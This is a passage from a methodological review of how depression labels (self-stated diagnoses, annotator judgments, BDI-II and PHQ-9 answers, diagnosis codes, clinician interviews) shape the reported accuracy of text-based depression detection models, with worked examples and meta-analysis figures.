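Six existing detectors all did better on users who explicitly stated their depression or showed recurring symptoms than on users with mixed or sparse evidence. A model's score on a dataset therefore depends partly on how many of the depressed users in that dataset say they are depressed.

### How proxy labels became the norm

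A 2013 study by De Choudhury and colleagues set off much of the social media research on depression. *Annotation Practices in Machine Learning Research On Depression* (Andrasz, 2023) describes how the study's participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, filled in a depression scale. But recruiting people one at a time limits the size of a dataset, and by the middle of the decade many researchers were searching for public statements of diagnosis to use as a proxy label. The 2015 CLPsych shared task, a competition on Twitter posts, used this method, as did the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset, a large collection from 2017.

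Researchers kept using these datasets because they could get them. Bucur and colleagues found 310 papers on depression in social media from 2019 to 2024, and most relied on datasets from competitions, including the 2015 one. Only 16 of the 59 newer datasets are free for anyone to download. Twitter and Reddit have also tightened access to their posts, which makes it harder to collect replacements with better labels.

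In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala and colleagues trained models to detect schizophrenia using several proxy labels, including public statements of diagnosis. The models did well on new users with the same kind of label but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. The same could easily happen with depression, since the labels come from the same kind of posts, but the study doesn't show that it does.

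### Annotators judging the posts

When people label posts by reading them, the labels depend on who the readers are and what they look for. For example, the eRisk lab, an annual competition run since 2017 as part of the European evaluation conference CLEF, uses the 21 symptoms of the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a self-report questionnaire that scores each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 63. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes how three annotators, one trained in psychology and two computer scientists, judged sentences from Reddit. A sentence counted for a symptom only if it was about that symptom and revealed something about the writer's own state.

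The annotators had written guidelines and a joint training session, and they saw the sentences before and after the one they were judging. Summed over the 21 symptoms, at least two annotators accepted 6,117 sentences, but all three accepted only 3,410 of those (56%). Agreement was highest for suicidal thoughts, where all three accepted 300 of 377 sentences. For feelings of punishment, all three accepted 33 of 111.

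Agreement can be higher when the question is broader. The two main annotators in Li and colleagues' audit agreed on the kind of evidence for 80% of users. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71.

Agreement between annotators doesn't make a label correct. Like the model, annotators see only the text, so both miss depressed people who write little about themselves. In the audit, 26 users from the depressed groups had written too little about themselves for the annotators to judge. Annotators with no other information might well have labelled them as healthy.

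### Questionnaire answers and the eRisk results

Questionnaire labels come from outside the text, so they allow a stricter test. The eRisk collections of 2019, 2020 and 2021 pair Reddit users' posting histories with their own answers to the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire. The collections cover only 20, 70 and 80 users, most of whom had marked symptoms. Their average total scores were 24.3, 22.5 and 28.4, in the questionnaire's moderate range.

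A model must work out from the posts how each user answered all 21 questions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, compare their own method with older ones. Theirs has a language model summarise the user's habits and outlook, find the posts most relevant to each question, and then answer as the user would. These are the best results from any method in their comparison:

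| Measure | 2020 collection | 2021 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with exactly the right answer | 43% | 35% |
| Users in the right severity category | 50% | 52% |
| Average error in the total (out of 63) | about 9 points | about 10 points |

Random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time. No method was best in every comparison. The new method reached 52% and an older one 51%, but with at most 80 users, each person accounts for more than a percentage point. The older method also relied on posts that people had annotated by hand.

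Papers define the severity categories differently. Xu and colleagues count totals of 0 to 13 as minimal depression, whereas Parapar and colleagues, like Manduru and Domeniconi, use 0 to 9. A total of 12 is minimal in one paper and mild in another, so the papers' category figures can't be compared directly.

People don't post about every symptom, which is part of the difficulty. Manduru and Domeniconi scored their model only on questions where it had found first-person evidence in the posts. That left 78% of the questions in the 2019 collection and 64% in each of the later two. Even on these, the model answered exactly right only 34% to 36% of the time.

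The number of passages a user had written about a symptom had almost no relation to how severe the user rated it (correlations of 0.02 to 0.03). Someone who complains of tiredness every week may still rate it as mild. When the model received every passage, however, its severity estimates rose with the number of passages (correlations of 0.48 to 0.51). Giving the model a smaller set of distinct passages increased the share of exact answers in all three collections.

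Systems score much higher on other eRisk tasks, which use different labels. In the 2025 early-detection task, systems read Reddit discussions in order and decided when to raise an alert about a user. The label only separated 102 depressed users from 807 controls, and sorting people into two groups is easier than reproducing 21 answers. The best system caught 94% of the depressed users, and 77% of its alerts were correct. Several others flagged nearly everybody, so only 11% of their alerts were correct.

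The newest eRisk task replaces people with language models that play characters. In 2025, three clinicians agreed on a BDI-II total for each of the 12 characters after reading the user data behind it. In 2026, systems had to estimate the totals of 20 characters through typed conversation. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) reports that the top run was off by an average of 4.7 points and put 55% of the characters in the right severity category.

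These characters are simulated, so the results, which look like a large improvement on 10 points, measure how well a system can recover a score that someone assigned to a character. One character denied being hard on itself in one session and said in another that it was harder on itself than usual. Only the collections from 2019 to 2021 test a model against answers that real people gave about themselves.

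### Diagnosis codes and questionnaires in the same records

Health records often contain both a clinician's diagnosis and the patient's own answers, so researchers can change the label and keep everything else the same. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, did this with the records of 644,387 adults from a US network of community health centres, covering 2012 to 2019. Their models used no text, only age, sex, race and other demographic details, vital signs such as blood pressure, other diagnoses, and social circumstances such as poverty.

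PHQ-9 scores and diagnosis codes often disagreed. On the PHQ-9, 43% of patients scored 10 or more, but only 19% had a diagnosis code for depression. Even among the 8,066 patients who scored 26 or 27, the top of the scale, only 44.5% had a code. To score that high, patients must report almost every symptom nearly every day and thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days. Clinicians had diagnosed depression in only 4.4% of patients with low scores.

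A missing code doesn't prove that the clinician missed the depression, because they may have attributed the symptoms to a physical illness or discussed them without recording a diagnosis. The 43% figure is not an estimate for the general population, because the network selected records of patients with mental disorders or with conditions such as diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure.

Tonge and Adams then trained one decision tree on each label and tested each tree on the 30% of patients they had held back. A decision tree makes a prediction using a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a patient is over a certain age.

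| Label | Patients with the label | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 19% | 0.63 | 33% | 86% | 37% |
| PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 28% | 87% | 3% |
| Both | about 0.6% | 0.63 | 30% | 87% | 1% |

Positive predictive value fell sharply, almost entirely because the second and third labels are rare. The AUC hardly changed. Lowering the PHQ-9 threshold to 20 raised sensitivity to 49% for the questionnaire label and 37% for the combined label, but the model trained on diagnosis codes still had better specificity.

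The larger change was in the models' most influential predictors. For the diagnosis code, the top five were an anxiety diagnosis, being recorded as White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For the questionnaire label, they were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and the two blood pressure readings. For the combined label, they were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, not having high blood pressure and being heterosexual.

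Race was therefore a leading predictor of who had a diagnosis, but not of who reported the worst symptoms. Tonge and Adams cite earlier research in which US physicians were less likely to diagnose or address mental health problems in Black patients than in white ones. A model trained on diagnosis codes can learn and repeat that pattern, and it would score well for doing so because the test labels contain the same bias.

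The comparison is limited because all three models were weak and a single decision tree is a crude method. The labels also differ in severity, not only in source, since a diagnosis code can cover mild depression but a score of 26 cannot. This may explain some of the change in predictors. Still, the study shows that models with similar AUCs can identify different people using different predictors.

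### Clinicians also disagree with each other

A clinician's opinion may not settle a conflict between questionnaires and diagnosis codes, because patients and physicians often see the symptoms differently. Tonge and Adams cite a study of more than 2,000 primary care patients in which physicians diagnosed depression in only 37.7% of those with high PHQ-9 scores. Agreement between patient and physician on individual symptoms was barely better than chance, with kappa ranging from 0.001 to 0.101.

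Two clinicians who see the same patient don't always agree on the diagnosis. Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-5) in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, at most about two weeks apart. Their agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28 (Regier et al., 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*).

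An invented example gives a sense of what that means. Two clinicians each see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses major depression in 30 of them. They agree on 15 of the diagnoses, and they agree that 55 patients don't have the condition, so they agree on 70 patients in all. If they had handed out their 30 diagnoses at random, they would have agreed on about 58. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

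kappa = (70 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58) = 0.29

A model that copied the first clinician perfectly would have a sensitivity of 50% against the second, because it would flag 15 of the second clinician's 30 cases.

The clinicians in the field trials interviewed patients in their usual way. Structured interviews are meant to reduce this kind of disagreement, but the comparison of the MINI and the CIDI showed that the choice of interview still affects who counts as depressed.

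### Which label suits which purpose

Annotators' labels are a good choice when the goal is to classify the text itself. A forum moderator looking for posts about despair needs to know what a reader would see in them, and the author's PHQ-9 score would help little. The same labels are a poor basis for estimating how many of the forum's users are depressed.

To estimate severity or follow it over time, researchers need questionnaire answers from the same weeks as the text, and more than one set per person. A public statement of diagnosis doesn't change when the person improves, and a diagnosis code often stays in the record long after the patient has recovered. This doesn't settle how well a questionnaire total measures depression.

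Diagnosis codes suit predictions about health services, such as how many patients will come to a clinic with a recorded diagnosis. When used as a label for depression itself, they leave out the undiagnosed people a screening tool is supposed to find.

To claim that a model detects major depression, researchers need to test it against structured interviews, conducted by interviewers who have not seen the text or the model's estimate. Interviewing thousands of people is rarely affordable, but researchers can train the model on a large set of cheap labels and save the interviews for the test. With 50 interviewed cases, a measured sensitivity of 75% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank two similar models, but precise enough to identify one that has only learned to recognise people who announce their diagnosis.

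## How far a questionnaire score can stand for depression

Many language studies count a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depression. When researchers checked this cutoff against interviews with large numbers of people, it identified most of those with major depression but also flagged many who didn't have it.

### The cut-off of 10 against interviews

Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. Each person had the questionnaire and the interview within two weeks of each other. In the 47 studies that used semi-structured interviews, which are designed for clinicians to conduct, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and the AUC was 0.90.

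The table applies their pooled figures for five cut-offs to an invented group of 1,000 people, of whom 100 have major depression.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | Share of flagged people who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 53% | 521 | 19% |
| 8 | 92% | 74% | 326 | 28% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 220 | 39% |
| 12 | 75% | 90% | 165 | 45% |
| 15 | 52% | 96% | 88 | 59% |

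A cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose a cut-off that way. The best choice depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. The DepressLLM researchers also tested their model with a cut-off of 5. In this invented group, that cut-off would label more than half of the people as depressed, and about four in five of those would not have major depression.

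The questionnaire's measured sensitivity depends on the type of interview it is compared with. A score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of only 64% against fully structured interviews, which follow a script, and 74% against the brief MINI. Specificity hardly changed, at 88% and 89%. Negeri and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to scripted interviews diagnosing depression in a substantial number of people who don't have it, whom the questionnaire then appears to miss.

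Results also differ widely between populations. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* tested the PHQ-9 on 676 chronic care patients in South Africa. A score of 10 or more identified 42% of the patients whom the interview classified as depressed, with a specificity of 97%. The depressed patients' average score was 9.4, below the cut-off. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* covers 27 tests of the PHQ-9 in 12 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, with sensitivities from 27% to 95%. Some of that spread comes from the cut-offs, which ranged from 4 to 15.

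The pooled figures are weak evidence about people who are already looking for help. Negeri and colleagues left out participants whom researchers had recruited from psychiatric services or because of known symptoms. Shani and Stade cite evidence that the PHQ-9 has low specificity in specialist mental health care. Users of a mental health app such as Ash, 82% of whom scored 10 or more, are probably more like those patients than like the people in the pooled studies.

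### Twice as many cases as the interviews find

*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) compared the share of people who score 10 or more on the questionnaire with the share who have major depression. It used 44 studies with 9,242 participants, all interviewed with the semi-structured SCID. Pooled across studies, 24.6% scored 10 or more and 12.1% had major depression.

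The gap follows from the sensitivity and specificity:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If 12.1% of a group has major depression and the questionnaire has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, it would flag about 23.5% of the group, close to the 24.6% that the researchers observed. That 23.5% is made up of 10.3% who have major depression and 13.2% who don't, so more than half of the people flagged would not have it. In a group with no depressed people, the questionnaire would still flag 15%.

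Questionnaires overstate the prevalence of depression most where it is rare. In studies where interviewers found depression in fewer than 10% of participants, the questionnaire's figure was on average 3.8 times as high. Where interviewers found it in 20% or more, the questionnaire's figure was 1.3 times as high.

Raising the PHQ-9 cut-off to 14 made its average estimate of depression prevalence match the interviews almost exactly, but more than half of the individual studies were still too high or too low by at least a quarter. Levis and colleagues estimate that a new study using 14 could give a prevalence anywhere from 14 percentage points below the interview figure to 15 above it. The PHQ-9's second scoring rule, which requires five symptoms on more than half the days, did no better.

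A questionnaire and an interview can also find similar rates of depression while identifying different people. A German national survey of 4,483 adults, reported in *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, found depression in 2.7% of participants using that second rule and in 3.9% using the scripted CIDI interview. Only 1.5% were cases on both measures, which is just over half of the questionnaire's cases and 38% of the interview's.

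A high PHQ-9 total doesn't establish a diagnosis of depression, partly because it leaves out two of the requirements, impairment in daily life and the absence of another medical cause. The questionnaire's developers also meant it for screening, where flagging too many people is acceptable because a clinician sees them afterwards. Levis and colleagues compare counting high scorers as depressed to counting every positive mammogram as breast cancer.

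The same correction applies to language studies. About 25% of the ChatGPT users whose histories Sehgal and colleagues collected scored 10 or more. If the pooled accuracy figures held for them, about 14% would have major depression. That number is only an illustration, because studies vary too much to correct any single one this way.

### A perfect model scored against the questionnaire

In the invented group of 1,000 people, the cut-off of 10 divides them like this:

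| | Scored 10 or more | Scored below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed according to the interview | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not depressed according to the interview | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| **Total** | **220** | **780** | **1,000** |

Suppose one model reads everyone's text and always agrees with the interview. It flags the 100 people in the top row. A second model has no idea who is depressed, but it picks up whatever makes people score high. It flags 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers, in both rows alike. Researchers who have only the questionnaire would report these results:

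| Measure against the questionnaire | Model that is always right | Model that follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85 of 220 = 39% | 176 of 220 = 80% |
| Specificity | 765 of 780 = 98% | 624 of 780 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 85 of 100 = 85% | 176 of 332 = 53% |
| Accuracy | 850 of 1,000 = 85% | 800 of 1,000 = 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68% | 80% |

Scored against the questionnaire, the perfect model appears to miss three in five cases. Its accuracy is 85%, only seven points above the 78% that a model flagging nobody would get. The second model scores much higher on sensitivity and balanced accuracy. Yet if the researchers interviewed everyone, they would find that the second model had caught 71 of the 100 depressed people and raised 261 false alarms, so only 21% of the people it flagged were depressed.

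The perfect model's sensitivity against the questionnaire always equals the questionnaire's own positive predictive value, because both are the share of people screening positive who are depressed, here 85 of 220. The predictive values that Negeri and colleagues give for other groups are therefore also the perfect model's sensitivities there. Its sensitivity would be 23% if 5% of people were depressed, 65% if 25% were, and 85% if half were. At a prevalence of 10%, it would rise to 46% among people with no existing diagnosis or treatment, for whom the questionnaire's pooled specificity was higher, at 89%.

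A bad model can also have a sensitivity of 39% against the questionnaire, so a low sensitivity is still not a good sign. The interview is a better reference than the questionnaire, but it is imperfect, since two clinicians often disagree about the same patient.

### What people think the questions ask

PHQ-9 respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Under these instructions, someone who oversleeps almost every day but is comfortable with it should answer "not at all", which scores 0. If they only counted the days, they would answer "nearly every day", which scores 3. The 3-point difference could raise their total from 9 to 12.

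In December 2025, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues, in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, reported how people respond to that example. They presented it to 503 US adults online and 349 people in a clinical study, all of whom had just completed a version of the PHQ-8. The clinical participants had all scored above 9. The researchers also asked how people had answered the questionnaire and how they would answer it in future. Seven clinical participants did not respond to these questions.

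| | Online sample (503) | Clinical sample (342) |
|---|---|---|
| **Comfortable oversleeper: "not at all"** | 54.7% | 15.5% |
| Comfortable oversleeper: "nearly every day" | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| **Had answered by how often problems bothered them** | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Had answered by how often problems occurred | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Had considered both | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| **Would answer by how often problems bothered them** | 22.3% | 9.9% |

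The bold rows show the interpretation that matches the instructions. Just over half of the online sample chose it for the oversleeper, but fewer than a quarter of either sample said they had answered the questionnaire that way or would do so in future.

The effect on the scores is harder to judge. In both samples, the total did not differ significantly between people who read the instructions differently, which is reassuring for anyone using it as a label. But in the clinical sample, people who answered by frequency scored lower on a second depression questionnaire than people who considered both frequency and bother. The relationship between most individual symptoms and that second questionnaire also varied with how people read the PHQ-8. The researchers count considering both as a misreading, which is strict because the question mentions both. The oversleeping example is also unusual, because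 few people feel hopeless nearly every day without being bothered by it.

Clinicians and patients also interpret the scores differently. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,408 patients at 14 family practice clinics in Wisconsin and 87 mental health clinicians. Most clinicians (79.3%) interpreted the scores as the severity of symptoms, but only 10.7% of patients had answered on severity alone. Another 28.6% had answered on frequency alone and 60.7% on a mixture. A clinician may take 3 points for tiredness to mean exhaustion when the patient meant mild tiredness every day.

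The PHQ-9 asks how often a symptom occurred, which people can confuse with how severe it was, so the text a language model reads may not match the label. A diary entry about one unbearable afternoon is strong evidence of severity, but a writer who counts days may score that symptom 0. The PHQ-9 also combines opposite problems in one question, such as poor appetite and overeating, so two people whose texts have nothing in common can give the same answer.

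### Other errors in self-report

Some people cannot report their feelings accurately because they have trouble identifying them, a difficulty called alexithymia that affects about 10% of the population. Lam, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, studied 299 Cantonese-speaking adults in Hong Kong, 194 of them with a current or past diagnosis of major depression. A psychiatrist rated everyone on the Hamilton scale, and most participants also filled in the HADS-D, a seven-item depression questionnaire. Among people without alexithymia, the questionnaire had an AUC of 0.78 against the psychiatrist's ratings. Among the 50 people with alexithymia, the AUC was 0.35, which means that a depressed person in this group was more likely to score below a non-depressed person than above one.

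Of the 50 people with alexithymia, 39 reported enough symptoms to score above the questionnaire's cut-off, and the psychiatrist rated 35 as depressed, but the scores did not separate the depressed people from the rest. The exact figure of 0.35 is unreliable because only 15 people were in the non-depressed group. The researchers also identified alexithymia by questionnaire, which makes this test of self-report circular. Language models that read transcripts of the spoken Hamilton interviews did much better for this group, but the depression labels came from the same interviews.

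Some people understand their feelings but would rather not admit them. The effect on depression scores may be small. In *Socially desirable responding in geriatric outpatients with and without mild cognitive impairment*, older patients who tended to present themselves favourably reported slightly fewer depressive symptoms, with correlations no stronger than −0.17. People seem more reluctant to report suicidal thoughts. *The Airman's Edge Project* cites research in which people, especially military personnel, under-reported these thoughts when their answers were not anonymous.

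This is awkward for language research, which has to link each questionnaire to a person's text. The Airman's Edge researchers had participants build their own identification codes from answers to personal questions, which can match up to 92.7% of responses over time without names. However, *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms* notes that anonymity may make people who are not patients feel less responsible for their answers, and that some research has found inflated scores.

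Physical illness raises scores. A person having chemotherapy might mark poor sleep, tiredness and poor appetite nearly every day, and trouble concentrating on several days. That adds up to 10 points without any low mood. Levis and colleagues warn that almost all their data came from patients in healthcare settings, where such symptoms may have added to the error.

Shani and Stade cite evidence that depression questionnaires may measure general distress or anxiety as much as depression itself. They also mention people who tend to agree or disagree with questions regardless of content. Distress matters most for text models because it probably affects language too. For example, it seems to make people use "I" more often. A model that has learned to recognise distress would therefore produce results that match scores from a questionnaire that also partly measures distress, and researchers would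 interpret the match as accuracy in detecting depression.

People may also report more problems the first time they answer a set of questions. Researchers test this by randomly assigning some participants to answer on two occasions and others only on the second. According to *No initial elevation on personality self reports* (Anvari et al., 2024), two such sets of experiments found that first-time respondents gave higher ratings of anxiety and of past mental and physical symptoms. *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, which describes four of these studies with 141 to 870 participants, found a larger effect for negative states and physical symptoms than for positive states. But *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) found combined effects between −0.05 and 0.14 standard deviations for people's mood at the moment of asking.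 The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so the findings on past symptoms are more relevant to it.

A dataset with one questionnaire per person contains only first-attempt scores, and *Bias in Self Reports* (2022) warns that this could inflate estimates of how common mental health problems are. In studies that track people over time, a drop in scores after the first attempt could look like recovery. If a woman's score drops from 11 to 9 only because she has seen the form before, a model that correctly finds no change in her writing would be marked wrong.

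### Self-ratings against clinician ratings

Patients' questionnaire scores correlate moderately with clinicians' ratings. *Agreement and Divergence Between Clinician-Rated and Self-Report Measures of Depression Symptom Severity* (Rubene-Kesele, Dechantsreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared four scales in 108 patients with major depression. The PHQ-9 questionnaire correlated at 0.55 with the clinician-rated MADRS, and the BDI-II questionnaire at only 0.38 with the clinician-rated Hamilton scale. Patients with identical clinician ratings differed widely in their own ratings, which tended to be higher than the clinicians'. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales*, a study of depressed inpatients, found somewhat stronger correlations of 0.58 and 0.59 between the Beck questionnaire and the two clinician scales.

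Agreement between questionnaire scores and clinicians' ratings improves during treatment. Keller, Holtmann and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, followed 224 adolescent inpatients with moderate to severe depression. The patients filled in the BDI-II, and clinicians interviewed and rated them without knowing which treatment each patient was receiving.

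| | Start | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with both ratings | 224 | 197 | 150 | 107 |
| Correlation between the ratings | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation of BDI-II totals | 8.7 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 14.3 |

In adults, too, a meta-analysis that Keller and colleagues cite found that the Beck and Hamilton scales correlated at 0.56 at the start of studies and 0.77 at the end.

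Part of the increase comes from how participants were selected. To join, the adolescents needed high scores on both scales, so they were all fairly similar at the start, and small errors were enough to change their ranking. Once some had recovered and others had not, the differences between patients were much larger than the errors. Keller and colleagues suspect that the patients had also come to see their symptoms as one illness, because their answers to different questions were more strongly correlated after four weeks than before.

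Agreement also depends on the symptom. Correlations for sadness rose from 0.32 to 0.62 in four weeks, while those for sleep rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. The pattern was different among the adult inpatients, whose self-ratings of sleep, appetite and weight loss grouped with the clinicians' ratings of the same symptoms, while their other self-ratings formed a separate group. That study's interpretation is that self-ratings capture a separate side of the illness. If so, a model trained on questionnaire answers learns partly different things from one trained on clinician ratings, even when both labels are accurate.

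### The case for self-report

People know their own low mood and loss of interest better than anyone else does. A clinician can observe slowed movement or a flat voice, but relies mostly on the person's answers to learn whether low mood or loss of interest has lasted two weeks. A diagnostic interview is therefore also partly a self-report, but it lets the interviewer ask what the person means.

The questionnaire also asks everyone the same questions, and the total doesn't depend on who adds up the answers, whereas clinicians vary more. In the study by Rubene-Kesele and colleagues, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.66 with each other, and the two clinician scales at 0.59. The difference is small for a sample of 108 patients, but it doesn't suggest that clinician ratings are more consistent.

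*Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* compared the two measures in 91 randomised trials to test whether patients who know they are having therapy exaggerate how much it helped. Self-reports showed slightly smaller benefits than clinician ratings, by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap was about the same, 0.10, in trials where the clinicians did not know which patients had received the therapy.

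The strongest argument for using a questionnaire score is that depression varies in severity. Shani and Stade point out that impairment rises steadily with symptoms, including symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, and that statistical tests usually find depression to be a continuum. People also move above and below the diagnostic threshold from week to week. Many of the 135 "false positives" in the invented group may therefore be unwell, even though a yes/no diagnosis puts them in the same category as people with no symptoms. Shani and Stade accept a well-tested questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 as an alternative to interviews.

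This argument supports using the total score but gives little support for a cut-off. Levis and colleagues found no evidence that any single score marks where impairment begins. Studies that turn the total into a yes/no label therefore rely on the questionnaire's main weakness, the cut-off, and lose the severity information that is its main strength.

Totals contain errors as well, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, estimated their size from 42,548 people in 94 studies. They started from the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's score and the score they would get from an error-free questionnaire:

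standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error

The √2 is there because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The result was 5.72 points for the PHQ-9 and 5.51 for the PHQ-8. The PHQ-9 figure implies a standard error of about 2.1 points for a single score, so a score of 12 is compatible with a true level from 8 to 16, a range that includes the cut-off.

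This error also affects models that predict severity. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that predicted everyone's true level exactly would still differ from their reported totals by about 1.6 points on average. A mean absolute error of 3 or 4 points is therefore less bad than it looks, because part of it comes from the label.

The questionnaire's error may be larger than this estimate. Wang and colleagues measured reliability by how closely the nine answers correlate on one occasion, because few studies repeat the questionnaire while the person's condition stays the same. That method misses anything that shifts all the answers at once, such as a bad morning.

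When tracking a person's depression over time, clinicians often treat a five-point change in questionnaire score as meaningful. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a five-point drop exceeds the threshold for 90% confidence (4.8 points) but not the one for 95%. Wang and colleagues suggest using six points in general practice and more in specialist mental health care. A change of two or three points is below all of these thresholds, so a model's failure to follow it in one person's questionnaire is very weak evidence about the model's accuracy.

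## Reading the reported accuracy

Three recent reviews pooled results from many studies, and each average corresponds to a model that is right about four times in five. The average is a poor guide to any single study or product, because results vary widely and each review used only the best model from each study.

### Three reviews with similar averages

Fisher and colleagues looked for studies that predicted depression from adults' own words, written or spoken, and that measured depression independently of the text. They pooled one result per dataset, which reduced their 129 results to 50. Forty-three of these included an accuracy figure, and the average was 80% (95% confidence interval 76% to 83%). The averages for other measures came from fewer studies: 0.78 for positive predictive value, 0.76 for sensitivity, 0.79 for AUC and 0.71 for balanced accuracy.

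In *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) were stricter about labels and accepted only a clinician's diagnosis or a PHQ-9 score. They also excluded studies that relied entirely on public datasets such as the DAIC interviews. From 3,067 records they kept 15 models from 11 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Seven models used transcribed speech and eight used written text such as messages, diaries and posts.

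The third review, *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025), pooled 36 studies of social media posts, half of them from Twitter. Their label standards were much looser. Sixteen studies used a questionnaire or a diagnostic manual, and the other 20 either relied on users' public statements of a diagnosis or gave no information about the label.

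Zhang and Phiri and their colleagues report their averages as r, at 0.605 and 0.630. This r is not the correlation between estimated and reported questionnaire totals. The reviewers calculated it mainly from each model's sensitivity and specificity, in three steps:

odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which converts to d = 1.53 and r = 0.61. Zhang and colleagues' average therefore corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%, and Phiri and colleagues' to about 81%. The Ash model's r of 0.67 is a correlation between two sets of scores, so it can't be compared with either average.

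### How far single studies fall from the average

In Fisher and colleagues' review, differences between the studies, rather than chance in who took part, account for 98% of the variation in accuracy (I²). I² doesn't show how large those differences are, but a prediction interval does, because it gives the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. Zhang and colleagues' interval runs from r = 0.14 to r = 0.85, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 56% to 95%. Fisher and colleagues give no interval, but the spread they estimate between studies implies one of roughly 51% to 94% accuracy.

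Reported accuracy varies partly because it depends on how many people in the sample are depressed. One study in Fisher and colleagues' review used emails that cancer patients wrote to their care teams. Only 127 of the 4,070 patients had a diagnosis code for depression. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, but a model that flagged nobody would have reached 96.9%. The model identified 13% of the depressed patients, and its AUC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The review's table also lists a positive predictive value of 92.5%, which must be an error, because the other figures in the row imply about 7%.

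Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, and it averaged nine points lower than plain accuracy. Only 16 studies contributed to its average, so some of the gap may reflect which studies were included.

The confidence intervals around the averages may also be too narrow. For sensitivity, Fisher and colleagues used each study's total sample size instead of the number of depressed people, so a sensitivity measured on 127 patients would count as if it came from 4,070. They call this conservative, but it makes each study look more precise than it is. The 40,983 observations behind the accuracy average also count some people more than once, since the whole review covers only 35,171 participants.

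Pooling one result per dataset kept the DAIC interviews, the source of more than half the results, from dominating the average. But much of what researchers know about methods still comes from these interviews, and there are only 189 in the original collection and 275 in the extended one. On these transcripts, the average error in the PHQ-8 total ranges from 3.2 to 9.0 points depending on the model. Some of the best results are probably due to chance, because researchers have made dozens of attempts on the same few people.

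Fisher and colleagues also tested which study features are associated with higher accuracy. Only the source of the text was a significant predictor in their regressions, and it explained 13.6% of the variation between studies.

| Source of the text | Results | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical interviews | 18 | 84% |
| Text messages and chats | 5 | 79% |
| Answers to open questions | 18 | 75% |
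| Exchanges with a therapist | 2 | 70% |

Interviews, most of which are transcripts of speech, have the highest average accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that models do best where someone has asked about symptoms. But two of the four averages are based on five or fewer results, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

The reviews disagree about which methods work best. In Fisher and colleagues' review, older classifiers and transformers both averaged 81%, and word-category features had the highest average of any kind of input, at 86% from five studies. Zhang and colleagues found that embeddings did better than traditional features such as word counts, with an r of 0.741 against 0.514. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the methods were tested on different people and texts. Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. For example, fine-tuning beat simpler methods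 on the Korean transcripts used for DepressLLM.

### What happens when reviewers pick the best model

Most studies test several models, and all three reviews kept only the best one from each study or dataset, so the average reflects only the best-performing models.

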